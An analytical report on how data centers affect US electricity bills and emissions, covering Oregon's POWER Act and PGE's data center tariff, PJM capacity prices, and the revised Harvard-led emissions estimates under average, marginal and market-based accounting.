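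The evidence for Oregon comes from a study that Amazon paid for. E3 compared what Amazon data centers pay with what it costs to serve them at four utilities, including Umatilla Electric Cooperative in eastern Oregon and Dominion in Virginia. In every case the payments matched or exceeded the added cost, with an average surplus of $3.4 million per data center. It matters more that the payments covered the cost than how large the surplus was. Spread over all of Dominion's deliveries in 2025, $3.4 million would cut the monthly bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours by about three cents, but a utility with dozens of data centers could collect that surplus many times over.

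A single site's cost is also weak evidence of how dozens of sites affect regional prices. When E3 projected the surplus to 2030, it modeled each data center in isolation and did not account for changes in supply and demand across the system. Umatilla Electric is also a poor guide to the rest of Oregon because it is a cooperative, and the POWER Act, the state's law on separate rates for large data centers, does not cover cooperatives.

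The evidence for Iowa and Nebraska is less direct. Iowa's affordable rates and surplus generation are consistent with data centers spreading fixed costs over more sales. In Nebraska, the Berkeley laboratory's data show lower prices for households and businesses alongside strong growth in business load. That combination would be surprising if data centers had been pushing costs onto households on a large scale, but household prices might still have fallen further without data centers.

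### Why both kinds of study can be right

The retail studies and the PJM estimates cover different periods. The laboratory's data run from 2019 to 2025, but PJM's high capacity prices began only in June 2025, so they affect just the last seven months. For most of the earlier period, utilities had spare capacity, and new supply was fairly cheap when they needed it. The laboratory warns in its slides that "the past may not be a prelude" and gives PJM as the example.

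E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* reports that the national average electricity price rose 2.5% more than inflation in 2025, after several years of roughly keeping pace with it. One year is too little to establish a trend, and a national average can't show whether data centers caused the increase. Natural gas also cost more in 2025 than in 2024, which may have contributed.

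The studies also measure different things. A retail price includes local wires, storm repairs, fuel and many other costs, while capacity made up 17% of PJM's wholesale costs in the first half of 2026. Even a tripling of capacity charges, as happened between the first halves of 2025 and 2026, can therefore raise a bill by a much smaller percentage. A study of retail prices can also miss the effect if a fall in another cost offsets it.

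Forecasts of future bills depend on which mechanism will dominate. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimate that demand from data centers could add 0.04 to 0.13 percentage points to annual US inflation by 2030 by raising wholesale power prices. They assume that wholesale costs make up half of a customer's bill, that suppliers pass on increases immediately and that regulators do nothing new to protect other customers. Beer and colleagues reasonably doubt the last assumption, because utilities have introduced at least 38 special tariffs for large customers since 2018, 30 of them in 2025 and 2026. But those tariffs divide a utility's own costs among its customers, so they can't by themselves lower a regional capacity price.

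Electricity prices depend more on how quickly demand is growing compared with supply than on how much electricity data centers use, so a state's data center share is a poor predictor of its bills. A state where data centers have used 15% of the electricity for a decade may already have the power plants to supply them, while one where the share rose from 2% to 6% in three years may not.

In PJM, data centers can raise electricity bills in other states. The July auction set a single price for the whole region, so expected demand in Northern Virginia raises capacity costs in Pennsylvania and Maryland. Beer and colleagues cite a study by the consultancy Charles River Associates for the Edison Electric Institute, a utility trade group. It found that customers in those two states had some of the Northeast's steepest rate increases, partly because of capacity prices. Data centers buy more than a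 quarter of the electricity Dominion sells, but its customers saw only a minor effect because the utility owns power plants.

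## Separate rates for data centers: Oregon's results so far

Oregon has begun charging its largest data centers separate rates, but only one utility has put them into effect so far. In July 2026, data center rates at Portland General Electric (PGE), Portland's largest electric utility, rose by an average of 29%, while household rates fell by 1.3%. In September, the state presented these figures as the first results of its new law. They come from a recalculation of how PGE divides its existing costs, so they don't yet show how the law affects bills over time.

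### What the POWER Act requires

The Protecting Oregonians With Energy Responsibility (POWER) Act, also known as House Bill 3546, covers facilities that can use 20 MW or more and mainly provide computing infrastructure, data processing, web hosting or related services. *POWER Act Implementation* (Moser and Stevens, 2026), a presentation by state utility commission staff, includes cryptocurrency mines in that definition. The act's definition doesn't include factories, even those that draw 50 MW.

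Investor-owned utilities must put these data centers in a separate rate class. The utility must either charge the class in proportion to the cost of serving it or charge particular costs to the data center that caused them. Each contract must last at least ten years and set a minimum payment based on projected electricity use, which the data center owes even if it uses less.

Secondary reports disagree about when the governor signed the law. Plural Policy's *HB 3546* (2025), a legislation tracker page, gives the date as 16 June 2025. Oladimeji (2026), in *Oregon Public Utility Commission Approves New Rate Class for Large Data Centers*, puts it in August.

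The legislature left most of the numbers to the Oregon Public Utility Commission, which regulates investor-owned utilities. The commission set PGE's numbers on 7 May 2026 in *Order No. 26-154* (2026). The order gave 10 June as the starting date, which some reports still repeat, but the new rates began on 8 July because the commission needed another month to review PGE's filing (OPB, *Oregon utility regulators delay PGE’s data center rate increase for a month*, 2026).

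### How PGE's new rates divide costs

The order created Schedule 96, a large-load tariff with special prices and contract terms for customers with very high demand. The July rate changes came mainly from a new way of dividing the cost of growth.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million a year on new plants and lines because peak demand has risen by 500 MW. Data centers account for 400 MW of that increase but only 15% of total peak demand. They would pay $15 million if the utility split the cost by share of total peak demand, and $80 million if it split the cost by share of growth. Portland General Electric uses share of growth for investments that growth made necessary, a method it calls the peak growth modifier. A similar adjustment applies to the cost of fuel and purchased power.

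PGE had proposed limiting the growth-based division of costs to three years at first and eventually ten. The Oregon Public Utility Commission removed the limit, so data centers will keep paying for a growth-related asset until someone shows that the way customers use the system no longer justifies the charge. Power lines and substations can last 50 to 70 years, much longer than either proposed limit.

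PGE's own testimony supports the change. The utility told the commission that growth in demand had brought in $40.8 million of revenue but had raised power costs by more than that, and that roughly $12.4 million of those costs was not being divided according to growth. Customers who did not cause the growth had therefore been paying part of its cost. The amount is small, about a third of 1% of what PGE collects in a year, but it excludes the cost of new lines and plants.

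### Minimum payments and long contracts

Schedule 96 also protects other customers if a data center uses less power than it requested or closes early. The data center must pay generation and transmission charges on at least 90% of its contracted capacity, even if it uses less. It also pays a flat charge that covers the full cost of expanding the local distribution system to serve it.

The minimum contract is ten years for a 20 MW customer and one year longer for each additional 10 MW, up to 30 years. The next table applies the rules to sites of four sizes. Its last column uses an assumed average draw of 79% of each site's contracted capacity.

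| Contracted capacity | Minimum contract | Least capacity billed | Surcharge per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MW | 10 years | 18 MW | none |
| 40 MW | 12 years | 36 MW | none |
| 100 MW | 18 years | 90 MW | $6.9 million |
| 220 MW | 30 years | 198 MW | $15.2 million |

PGE and the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, wanted companies to pay for at least 80% of the capacity they reserve. A coalition of environmental groups replied that a lower minimum would encourage companies to reserve too much. For example, a company willing to pay for at least 90 MW could reserve 112.5 MW under an 80% minimum, but only 100 MW under a 90% minimum.

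The commission's own reasoning for 90% is less precise. PGE's data centers have a load factor (average demand relative to peak) of 79%. The commission inferred that other customers could use the same plants and lines about 20% of the time, though not always when they needed them, and chose the midpoint between 80% and 100%. But a load factor doesn't show how often equipment is free. A data center that drew 79% of its peak in every hour but one would have a load factor of about 79%, yet some of its capacity would be free in all but that one hour. The 90% figure is a reasonable compromise, but it doesn't measure the cost that data centers impose.

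If a 100 MW data center closes after five years of its 18-year contract, it owes the minimum charges for the other 13 years, plus the remaining value of the distribution equipment that PGE built for it. PGE refunds some or all of this if another customer takes over the capacity within three years. For each hour that a data center exceeds its contracted capacity, it owes a penalty of four times the transmission rate and one and a half times the generation rate on the excess.

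These terms could make PGE's demand forecasts more reliable, because developers can no longer reserve capacity cheaply and decide later whether to build. But developers could still apply to several utilities before signing, so some duplicate requests will remain.

### The surcharge and the connection queue

Customers with a contracted capacity of 100 MW or more pay an extra cent per kilowatt-hour. The charge funds home repairs, energy efficiency and small local energy projects for households that struggle with their bills. The commission argued that very large loads raise regional costs in ways that are hard to measure, for instance by using up scarce clean power and transmission capacity. Commission staff and PGE opposed the charge.

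Only sites of 100 MW or more pay the surcharge. A 100 MW site pays almost $7 million a year, while a 99 MW site with the same load factor pays nothing, so some companies will have a reason to stay just below the threshold. The average hyperscale site in the Harvard-led inventory is 40 MW, so it would not pay the surcharge.

The queue is the most contested part of the order. A 2021 state law, House Bill 2021, requires PGE to cut emissions from the electricity it sells to 80% below a baseline by 2030, 90% by 2035 and 100% by 2040. These limits stay the same even if demand grows, so PGE can't connect a Schedule 96 customer until there is a reliable plan to supply it without putting the targets at risk.

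A customer can shorten the wait by paying for its own emissions-free power, buying from another supplier, agreeing to cut its demand when the grid is strained, or funding energy savings elsewhere in PGE's territory. A company with a workable plan can move ahead of one without such a plan. The commission rejected the developer Verrus's request for a separate class for flexible data centers because each site's value to the grid depends on its location. It will instead consider credits for flexibility in individual contracts.

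### What happened to rates

The Oregon Public Utility Commission's July news release, *PUC approves PGE rate updates resulting in higher bills for data centers*, has the clearest figures.

| Customers | Average change in rates, 8 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Data centers | +29% |
| Households | −1.3% |
| Commercial | −2.1% |
| Other industrial | −1.4% |

Samayoa (2026) reported the data center increase as 29.7%, but the commission has consistently used 29%. The percentages for commercial and industrial customers also differ slightly from those in June presentations because PGE revised its filing before the vote.

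A typical household that uses 780 kilowatt-hours a month saves about $1.91, which implies a previous bill of around $147. *Portland General Electric's data center customers to pay more for electricity* (Samayoa, 2026) reports that a watchdog group put the earlier price at about 8 cents per kilowatt-hour for data centers and close to 20 cents for households. A 29% increase would raise the data center price to a little over 10 cents. Data centers still pay much less than households, but that alone isn't evidence of a subsidy, since a large site takes power at high voltage and doesn't need the neighborhood lines that homes do.

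In September, *Oregon's POWER Act Delivers Lower Rates for Oregon Families and Businesses*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, announced the commission's first report to the legislature under the act. Its figures for households and data centers are the same as July's. Governor Tina Kotek said the law "is working as intended".

That conclusion is preliminary. PGE calculated the percentages by taking the total revenue that regulators had already allowed it to collect and dividing it among customers under the new method, so the change moved costs from one group to another without lowering the total. The calculation is solid, because commission staff and outside parties checked it against the order, and it shows that the old method charged data centers less than the new one does. It can't show whether households will pay less in 2027 than they would have without the law.

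The savings are also small compared with other changes in PGE's prices. OPB's *Utility watchdogs accuse PGE of skirting new law* (2025) reported that PGE raised household rates by 50% over five years, partly to pay for upgrades and growth. For a household whose monthly bill is now $147, that increase is about $49 a month, and the new rates offset 4% of the increase.

PGE has since asked for another $178.8 million a year, about 4.8% more revenue, according to a news release collected under the Oregon Public Utility Commission's *Oregon PUC Approves Avion Water Rate Agreement* (2026). If every customer's rates rose by 4.8%, the typical household would pay about $7 more a month, over three times what it has just saved. The actual increase will differ by customer class, and the commission will decide it by June 2027. That case will test the law better than the July figures do, because it will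 show how much of PGE's new spending the growth-based method assigns to data centers.

A few months of data also can't show whether the contract terms work. The terms apply to future agreements, and no data center has yet had time to sign one, fall short of its forecast and leave. The data can't show whether higher rates discourage construction either, because the permit freeze and the shortages of land and power also discourage it.

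Better evidence should be available from June 2027, when PGE must file its first annual report on Schedule 96 customers. The report will include their number, total electricity use and peak demand. At least one utility will then have metered data on the electricity use of large data centers, instead of estimates based on commercial databases.

### Most of the load lies outside the new rates

The POWER Act covers three investor-owned utilities: PGE, Pacific Power and Idaho Power. Idaho Power has no large data centers in Oregon, according to the governor's office. The act doesn't apply to cooperatives, public utility districts or city utilities, so it leaves out much of eastern Oregon, including Amazon sites that Umatilla Electric Cooperative serves.

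A rough estimate from the commission's figures is that the July rates applied to 15% to 19% of Oregon's data center load. Household savings come to about $20 million a year across PGE's 858,000 residential customers, and PGE's latest request implies total revenue of about $3.7 billion. If the 29% data center increase paid for all the other classes' cuts, it raised roughly $50 million to $60 million a year, and PGE's data centers had been paying about $170 million to $210 million. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, those earlier payments would buy 2.1 to 2.6 TWh, compared with the 14.0 TWh that all of Oregon's data centers used in 2025. The share would be somewhat higher if part of the 29% is the new surcharge, but the July rates would still not cover most of the state's data center load.

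In November, the Oregon Public Utility Commission approved a framework under which Pacific Power will charge each future data center directly for the cost of serving it, through an individual agreement. The commission chose individual agreements over a shared method like PGE's because Pacific Power's territory is rural and spread out. The framework includes the same one-cent surcharge for very large sites.

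Customers of cooperatives and public districts have a different protection. Many of these utilities buy power from the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal agency that sells electricity from the region's dams. Data centers don't qualify for Bonneville's lowest rates because the agency treats them as new large loads, as Bayer told the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee in May. This should keep data centers from using up the cheapest hydropower, but it doesn't determine who pays for a cooperative's new lines and substations.

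The gap in coverage could also weaken the act where it applies. A company that finds Schedule 96 too strict can build in a cooperative's territory, which House Bill 2021's emissions limits don't cover either. PGE's customers could then face higher regional power costs and receive no payments from the data center. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board, which represents household and small business customers, agreed at a January hearing that this was a risk. The commission also agreed, but replied that it still had to enforce the law for the utilities under its authority.

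### Where the parties still disagree

The Citizens' Utility Board has its strongest case in Hillsboro, where PGE built two substations, Shute and Evergreen, as part of a larger reliability project. The board testified that the substations serve no households and that data centers and other large customers should pay for them. PGE answered that the project serves several kinds of customers but gave no breakdown. The commission found too little evidence to reassign the cost and ordered PGE to study who caused the upgrades and who uses them.

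The dispute matters beyond two substations because PGE first decides which investments are "growth-related". If it labels an expansion a general reliability project, every class shares the cost and the new method has no effect. The Oregon Citizens' Utility Board (2026) wrote in its opening brief that data center demand was growing at an unprecedented scale and speed. OPB reported that demand from the industrial class that includes data centers rose by nearly 70% over the past decade, compared with about 10% for households. With one class growing so much faster, a method that depends on the utility's labels needs close review.

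The board also objected that PGE builds equipment for data centers up to two years before they open and can immediately start charging all customers for it. The commission shared the concern because Oregon law bars utilities from charging for property they are not yet using to serve customers, but it left the question for a later rate case.

PGE mainly argues that a power grid is a shared network. A line built for one customer can carry power to others, and plants run to meet total demand, so assigning each asset to a single class would often be arbitrary. The commission largely accepted this and charges a data center directly for a transmission asset only when the asset serves no other customer. PGE also argued that the connection queue is illegal because a utility must serve everyone in its territory. That argument is less persuasive, since the queue delays service without refusing it,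 and PGE already made large customers wait for capacity.

Amazon argued that the queue discriminates against large customers and may move data centers to another utility without reducing emissions. The second point is the companies' best argument, because the rules leave out so much of Oregon. The Data Center Coalition called the rules "out of step" with other states, Oladimeji reports. It also warned that regulators could use a growth-based method to push rates in whatever direction they wanted, and said no other customer class faces minimum demand charges. But the commission expects some sites above 100 MW to require over $100 million in utility spending on transmission alone, and few other customers can require that much.

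### Rules in other states

E3 counted at least 38 special tariffs for large customers nationwide, so separate treatment is no longer unusual. Oregon's terms are strict by comparison. Among the utilities that PGE cited, only Kentucky Power has a 90% minimum for generation, and it applies to customers above 150 MW.

Virginia's regulators approved a separate rate class in November 2025 for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more, starting in 2027. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and make minimum payments of 85% for transmission and distribution and 60% for generation. In Oregon, a 100 MW site in PGE's territory must commit for 18 years and make a minimum payment of 90% for generation. A law like Oregon's would have nothing to regulate in Nebraska, because public bodies and cooperatives supply customers there and set their own rates.

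The industry prefers Minnesota's approach. Agreements with large data centers there run for 15 years with an 80% minimum payment, and a fee helps pay to insulate low-income housing. Google has proposed a large package of wind, solar and battery projects in the state. Google's Ellen Zuckerman told Oregon's advisory committee that the POWER Act was a missed opportunity compared with Minnesota's more collaborative approach. Google has an interest in looser terms, and the two states are more similar than her comment suggests, since both use long contracts, minimum payments, exit fees and clean energy conditions.

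### The advisory committee and the pause on construction

Kotek set up the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee in January 2026 to recommend statewide policy. Its seven members were due to deliver a cost-benefit analysis of data centers by mid-September, but Kotek changed the assignment shortly before the deadline, and the committee instead published 20 pages of preliminary lessons and questions (The Corvallis Advocate, *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers*, 2026). The public could comment until 24 October (Baumhardt, *Nine months in, Kotek’s Data Center Advisory Committee shares many questions*, 2026). Oregon is therefore preparing new laws without the full cost-benefit analysis it had planned.

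The committee's recommendations came out at the start of December. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) lists halving property tax breaks, banning nondisclosure agreements, reporting water use in detail and creating a state office to oversee the industry. The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy* (2026) adds protecting prime farmland and requiring 100% clean energy. McNamara's *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half* (2026) also emphasizes ending secrecy over the resources data centers use.

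The tax proposal involves more money than the new rates. Data centers received more than $450 million in Oregon tax breaks last year, so half of that would be more than $225 million, about four times the amount that the July change appears to have shifted among PGE's customers. The immediate effect would be smaller if existing agreements kept their terms. A clean energy requirement could do more to close the gap in the POWER Act if legislators applied it to data centers that buy from cooperatives and public districts.

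Kotek has also slowed construction directly. In August she canceled the sale of about 32 acres of state land in Salem for a data center. In September she announced a one-year pause on approving data centers on state land or in state buildings (Baumhardt 2026, *Kotek pauses data centers on state land*; Webster 2026, *Oregon governor sets broad-based pause on data centers*). The pause did not cover private land, and demonstrators at the Capitol asked for more. The October permit freeze went further. Kotek also supports moratoriums on new construction until the legislature can pass statewide safeguards in 2027.

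## Estimates of emissions from this electricity

The 403 hyperscale data centers in the Harvard-led inventory account for about 25.7 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, roughly as much as Denmark emits. In June 2026 the same researchers had estimated about 45 million tons for the same 82 TWh. They appear to have averaged only power plants that burn fuel, leaving out nuclear reactors, dams, and wind and solar farms. The correction removes the basis for a widely repeated claim that US data centers run on unusually dirty power.

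### How the study assigns emissions

Electricity from many plants mixes on the grid, so nobody can trace a data center's supply to particular ones. Guidi and colleagues assume that every plant in a balancing authority's region supplies the data centers there in proportion to its yearly output, so a plant that generates 10% of the region's electricity supplies 10% of their load. They multiply each plant's portion by its emissions per kilowatt-hour, taken from eGRID, the Environmental Protection Agency's database of US power plants. Dividing total emissions by the data centers' total electricity use gives the carbon intensity, in grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour.

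Virginia's main balancing authority is PJM, so its data centers get PJM's generation mix, which includes coal plants in other states. The next table applies that mix to the 21.4 TWh the published paper gives for Virginia. The emission rates are round, typical values for each fuel and do not come from the study.

| Source | Share of PJM's mix | Electricity assigned to Virginia's sites (TWh) | Typical rate (g/kWh) | CO2 (million metric tons) |
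|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gas | 45.5% | 9.7 | 400 | 3.9 |
| Coal | 13.8% | 3.0 | 1,000 | 3.0 |
| Nuclear | 33.1% | 7.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Renewables | 6.8% | 1.5 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Other | 0.8% | 0.2 | varies | small |
| Total | 100% | 21.4 | about 320 | about 6.9 |

*Oregon Data Centers Use More Power Than Any State but Virginia* (Megaw, 2026) reports a published estimate for Virginia of 6.95 million tons, or 325 g/kWh. The rough calculation comes very close to this estimate.

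The method's limits matter more in some regions than in others. It assumes each data center uses only power generated in its own region, although balancing authorities constantly trade electricity. It uses yearly averages, so it can't show whether a site draws more power on hot afternoons, when dirtier plants may be running. The plant data are for 2023, about a year before the period the inventory covers. eGRID may also miss generators on customers' own sites, which becomes a bigger problem if data centers build their own gas plants.

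### Why the estimate fell by more than 40%

The Harvard-led group has released four sets of results since 2024, and figures from all of them are still in circulation.

| Version | Data centers | Electricity (TWh) | CO2 (million metric tons) | Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | Compared with the US average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | 2,132 of all types | 192.6 | 105.6 (all greenhouse gases) | 548 | 48% above |
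| Early 2026 draft | 403 hyperscale | 93.7 | over 52 | about 561 (calculated) | 52% above |
| June 2026 preprint | 403 hyperscale | 81.8 | 44.6 (range 37 to 54) | 545 | 48% above |
| Published paper, November 2026 | 403 hyperscale | 82 | 25.7 (range 21 to 31) | about 313 (calculated) | about 15% below (calculated) |

The emissions estimate fell between the early 2026 draft and the June preprint because two inputs changed. Lowering the load coefficient from 0.663 to 0.58 reduced the sites' estimated electricity use, which cut emissions by more than 6 million tons. Switching from 2022 to 2023 plant data cut another 1.4 million tons.

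Neither change is likely to explain the further drop to 25.7 million tons. The electricity estimate stayed the same, and the last update to the plant data changed the result by 3%, so another year of data would be unlikely to change it by 42%. The cause has to be inferred from the numbers, because Dominici, the study's senior author, gives the new total without explaining the revision, as do the news reports by Megaw and by Borenstein and McDermott (*Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution*, 2026).

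There are two ways to calculate a region's average emission rate. A total output rate divides the region's emissions by all the electricity it generates, while a combustion rate divides them only by the electricity from plants that burn fuel. In a region that gets half its power from gas and half from dams, the combustion rate is twice the total output rate. Only the total output rate describes the average kilowatt-hour a customer receives.

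In their June preprint, Guidi and colleagues give PJM's carbon intensity (CI) as 535 g/kWh and, in one passage, label the figure "combustion CI". Coal makes up about 23% of PJM's fossil generation and gas most of the rest. At the typical emission rates in the Virginia table, this fossil generation would average about 540 g/kWh, very close to the preprint's figure. Fossil fuels supply 60% of PJM's electricity, so the average over all its generation would be about 320 g/kWh, almost exactly the published figure.

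The preprint's fuel shares also rule out 545 g/kWh as a true national average. Fossil fuels supply 54% of the electricity assigned to the data centers, so the fossil plants would have to emit about 1,010 g/kWh to bring the overall average to 545. Only coal plants emit that much, and most of the fossil power came from gas. The formulas in the preprint's supplement are correct as written, since they include every plant, so the mistake was probably in the emission rates the researchers used.

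Oregon's revision also fits this explanation. It lowered the state's estimated carbon intensity by 73%, from 440 to 119 g/kWh, compared with 39% for Virginia. A combustion rate overstates carbon intensity most where dams supply much of the power, so correcting it should lower Oregon's figure more than Virginia's.

### Do data centers use dirtier power than average?

In the June preprint, about 90% of the data centers' electricity use was in regions with a carbon intensity above the US average. Dominici now puts that share at about a quarter. Dividing 25.7 million tons by 82 TWh gives 313 g/kWh, which is below the average of about 370 the group used for comparison in June. That average comes from Our World in Data, which may not count emissions exactly as eGRID does, so the 15% gap is approximate. Even so, the new figures contradict the claim that data centers' electricity is 48% more carbon-intensive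 than average.

The old claim has spread beyond the group's own papers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie, for example, uses 548 kilograms per megawatt-hour and "48% above the national grid average" in *Decarbonising data centres*. Those numbers match the 2024 preprint, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era*, which has the same implausible pattern. Its table of leading states lists a carbon intensity of 875 g/kWh for the region around Portland, the highest in the table and far above those of the regions that serve Virginia and Texas.

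The fossil share is still about 54%, and emissions are still two to three times the 10.5 million tons in the last peer-reviewed estimate, for 2018, although the two studies used different data and methods. The June estimate was a 3.5- to 5-fold increase. Several outside experts told Borenstein and McDermott of the Associated Press that the published results were realistic. Their article gives the same total in US short tons, 28.3 million. Dominici's comparison with Michigan in that article fits the study's upper estimate of electricity use but not its emissions estimate, since Michigan emits well over 100 million tons a year.

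Dominici writes that electricity in Wyoming produces more than twice as much carbon per unit as electricity in Oregon. The June figures were 1,035 and 440 g/kWh, respectively. Oregon's figure is now 119 g/kWh and Wyoming's grid relies heavily on coal, so the true ratio is probably much higher.

The published range of 21 to 31 million tons reflects only uncertainty about how hard the data centers run. It doesn't include possible errors in the inventory or the effect of a different accounting method, which can be larger.

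### Average and marginal emissions

Guidi and colleagues use average accounting, which divides existing emissions among all customers. Marginal accounting estimates how much total emissions change when a new customer connects to the grid. The two methods can give very different estimates for the same data center.

When a data center opens in Virginia, the extra electricity comes mostly from gas and coal plants that had room to run more. PJM's nuclear reactors can add little because they already run close to full output, and wind and solar farms produce whatever the weather allows. An average hyperscale site using 0.2 TWh a year would account for 65,000 tons of emissions a year at PJM's average rate of 325 g/kWh. If the plants that respond are typical of PJM's fossil fleet, at about 535 g/kWh, the site's marginal emissions would be 107,000 tons.

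That makes the June preprint's number a crude guide to marginal emissions, though it was not intended as one. A proper marginal estimate has to identify which plants respond in each hour, which could be efficient gas plants emitting 400 g/kWh or old coal plants emitting 1,000 g/kWh.

Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues use estimates of this kind, which give the emissions from one more unit of demand by season and hour in 13 US regions. Data centers that opened between 2010 and 2023 averaged 21 MW of capacity and 69,000 tons of emissions a year. For those opening between 2024 and 2030, the averages are around 100 MW and 283,000 tons. At the load factor of 0.67 that they assume, this works out to about 560 g/kWh for the earlier group and 480 g/kWh for the later one, or roughly 510 and 440 g/kWh if the tons are short tons. Either way, the marginal rate is at least 40% above the 313 g/kWh average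 for hyperscale sites.

Average accounting works for an inventory because all customers' emissions add up to the actual total. If every customer in PJM used 535 g/kWh, they would together report about 65% more CO2 than the region's plants emitted. But a state deciding whether to approve a campus needs to know how much CO2 the campus would add, and the average is misleading for that purpose. Guidi and colleagues recommend marginal methods for decisions about where and when to run data centers.

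Most marginal estimates describe how existing plants respond in the short run, but a data center operates for decades, long enough for its demand to affect which plants companies build and which old ones they close. Short-run rates overstate the effect on emissions if the demand leads to new wind farms, and may understate it if the demand keeps a coal plant open for ten more years.

Some developers are building gas plants alongside their data centers. Feldscher (2026) reports in *Greenhouse emissions expected to surge from gas-powered AI data centers* that such projects could lead to hundreds of millions of tons of emissions in the coming years. If a data center runs on its own gas turbines, estimates should count the emissions from those turbines, regardless of the regional grid's energy mix.

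### How much location matters

Dominici writes that where a data center is built matters to the climate almost as much as what it does. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues conclude that policies to steer data centers toward cleaner regions would do little to reduce their total emissions. These statements are compatible because the first is about the location of a data center, and the second is about the effect of policies meant to influence that location.

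The difference between regions is large for a single project. For the whole industry, Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues separate the change in emissions caused by greater electricity use from the change caused by shifts in location. Between 2010 and 2025, shifts in location made carbon emissions 4% lower, and damage from local air pollution 12% lower, than they would otherwise have been. Between 2024 and 2030, growth in electricity use accounts for about 97% of the projected increase in both.

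That is good evidence that emissions are rising because the industry is growing, rather than because it is moving to dirtier grids. It is weaker evidence about siting policy, because the calculation uses the locations that companies have chosen or announced. The mix of those locations is changing little, but the calculation doesn't test how much a strong policy could change it. The calculation also holds each region's emission rates at their 2023 level, which becomes less realistic toward 2030.

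### What clean power purchases change

Large technology companies buy a great deal of renewable electricity by contract, and many report very low emissions as a result. They use market-based accounting, which lets a company subtract electricity from its total if it has bought renewable certificates for it. Location-based accounting calculates emissions from the local grid's mix of power sources, regardless of contracts.

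Companies' reported emissions can be far lower than their location-based emissions. According to Computing's *Big Tech's datacentre emissions much higher than officially reported*, Meta reported 273 tons for 2022, but its location-based emissions were more than 3.8 million tons. For Microsoft's data centers, the two figures were 280,782 tons and 6.1 million tons.

Guidi and colleagues use the location-based method and leave out power purchase contracts unless someone can independently verify that the clean generation matched the data center's use over time. Their estimates for Oregon and Iowa would therefore be the same whether every operator there had bought enough wind power to cover its whole load or none.

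A hypothetical Virginia data center that uses 1 TWh a year illustrates what each method counts. The regional emission rates are 325 g/kWh on average and 535 g/kWh at the margin.

| What the company buys | Location-based average (tons) | Market-based (tons) | Marginal (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clean power | 325,000 | about 325,000 | 535,000 |
| Certificates from a wind farm that already exists | 325,000 | 0 | 535,000 |
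| The output of a new wind farm in the region | slightly under 325,000 | 0 | close to 0 |

The second row illustrates the main objection to market-based accounting. The wind farm would have run anyway, so buying its certificates lets the buyer claim the power but doesn't change how much coal and gas the region's power plants burn.

The last row shows a problem with the location-based method. If the wind farm exists because of the contract, the company has offset most of the emissions it added, but its location-based emissions barely change because the method spreads the benefit over every customer in the region. The marginal result holds only if nobody would have built the farm without the contract and the farm displaces plants about as dirty as those that run for the data center. A solar farm, for example, cannot displace any plants at night.

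The research institute Öko-Institut argues in *Climate Divide Data Centers* that the decisive factor is the emissions of the electricity that physically reaches data centers. This is the right basis for describing the fuel burned to supply them, but it doesn't show whether a company pays for new clean plants or buys cheap certificates.

At the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026, the hosts and the International Telecommunication Union launched a voluntary pledge for companies and countries to run data centers on clean power and be more open about their emissions, Borenstein and McDermott report. Under market-based accounting, a company could meet such a pledge even if its data centers caused gas plants to run more.

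### The estimate of $25 billion in damages

In the NBER paper, Muller also estimates that pollution from about 2,800 data centers of all types costs about $25 billion a year, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. Texas and Virginia account for 30% of that cost. The 2,800 data centers used roughly three times as much electricity in 2025 as the 403 hyperscale sites.

That sum includes harm from local air pollution and from greenhouse gases. Muller estimates the harm from local air pollution with AP4, a model that follows pollutants from power plants to the people who breathe them and puts a dollar value on the damage, most of which comes from early deaths. Muller estimates the harm from greenhouse gases by multiplying emissions by the social cost of carbon, an estimate of the worldwide harm from emitting one more ton.

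Damages of $25 billion from 250 TWh work out to about 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, nearly as much as the average Oregon customer paid for electricity in 2024. Muller also finds that the damages equal about 5% of the industry's economic output nationally but exceed its output in some regions.

Most of the $25 billion probably comes from carbon. The figures of Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues imply local pollution damages of $8 to $10 per megawatt-hour, or $2.1 billion to $2.4 billion for Muller's data centers. At their marginal emission rates, the remaining $23 billion or so would correspond to a social cost of carbon between $160 and $210 per ton, a range that includes the $190 the EPA adopted in 2023. If this reading is right, the total depends mainly on how economists value future climate damage.

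The emissions estimate also depends on the accounting method. According to Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues, Muller's estimate uses marginal emission rates. Average rates would give a lower total. A marginal rate measures the effect of a small change in demand, but removing every US data center would be a very large change. Some of the plants that responded would be different from those that respond to one more megawatt-hour today.

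In a preliminary comparison, Muller finds that damages from AI's electricity use are small relative to its potential productivity gains. However, many of those gains are still forecasts, while the damages come from electricity that data centers have already used. The gains may also go to different people than those who breathe the pollution.

### Oregon's emissions gap

Oregon is the clearest example of how much average and marginal emissions can differ. Hydropower is the state's largest source of electricity, and Megaw reports 1.33 million tons for Oregon's 56 hyperscale sites, at 119 g/kWh. Virginia's sites use less than twice as much electricity as Oregon's but account for more than five times the emissions. In the June preprint, Oregon ranked second among the states for emissions. At PJM's corrected rate, Ohio's sites account for about 2.9 million tons, more than twice Oregon's total.

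Oregon's average emissions rate can understate the emissions caused by a new data center. The yearly output of the Columbia River dams depends on rain and snow, so when demand rises, the extra electricity has to come from elsewhere. Gas plants in the region can run more, or utilities can buy power on the wholesale market. The Northwest can also sell less hydropower to neighboring states, whose own gas plants then make up the difference, so the additional emissions occur there.

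ECOnorthwest and the University of Virginia project that Oregon's data centers will use 10.8 TWh more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, though this may be too high. If the extra electricity comes from gas plants that emit 400 g/kWh, its carbon intensity will be more than three times the state's average.

| Source of the additional 10.8 TWh | Rate (g/kWh) | Additional CO2 (million metric tons a year) |
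|---|---|---|
| The average mix for Oregon's hyperscale sites | 119 | 1.3 |
| Half new wind and solar, half gas | 200 | 2.2 |
| Gas plants | 400 | 4.3 |

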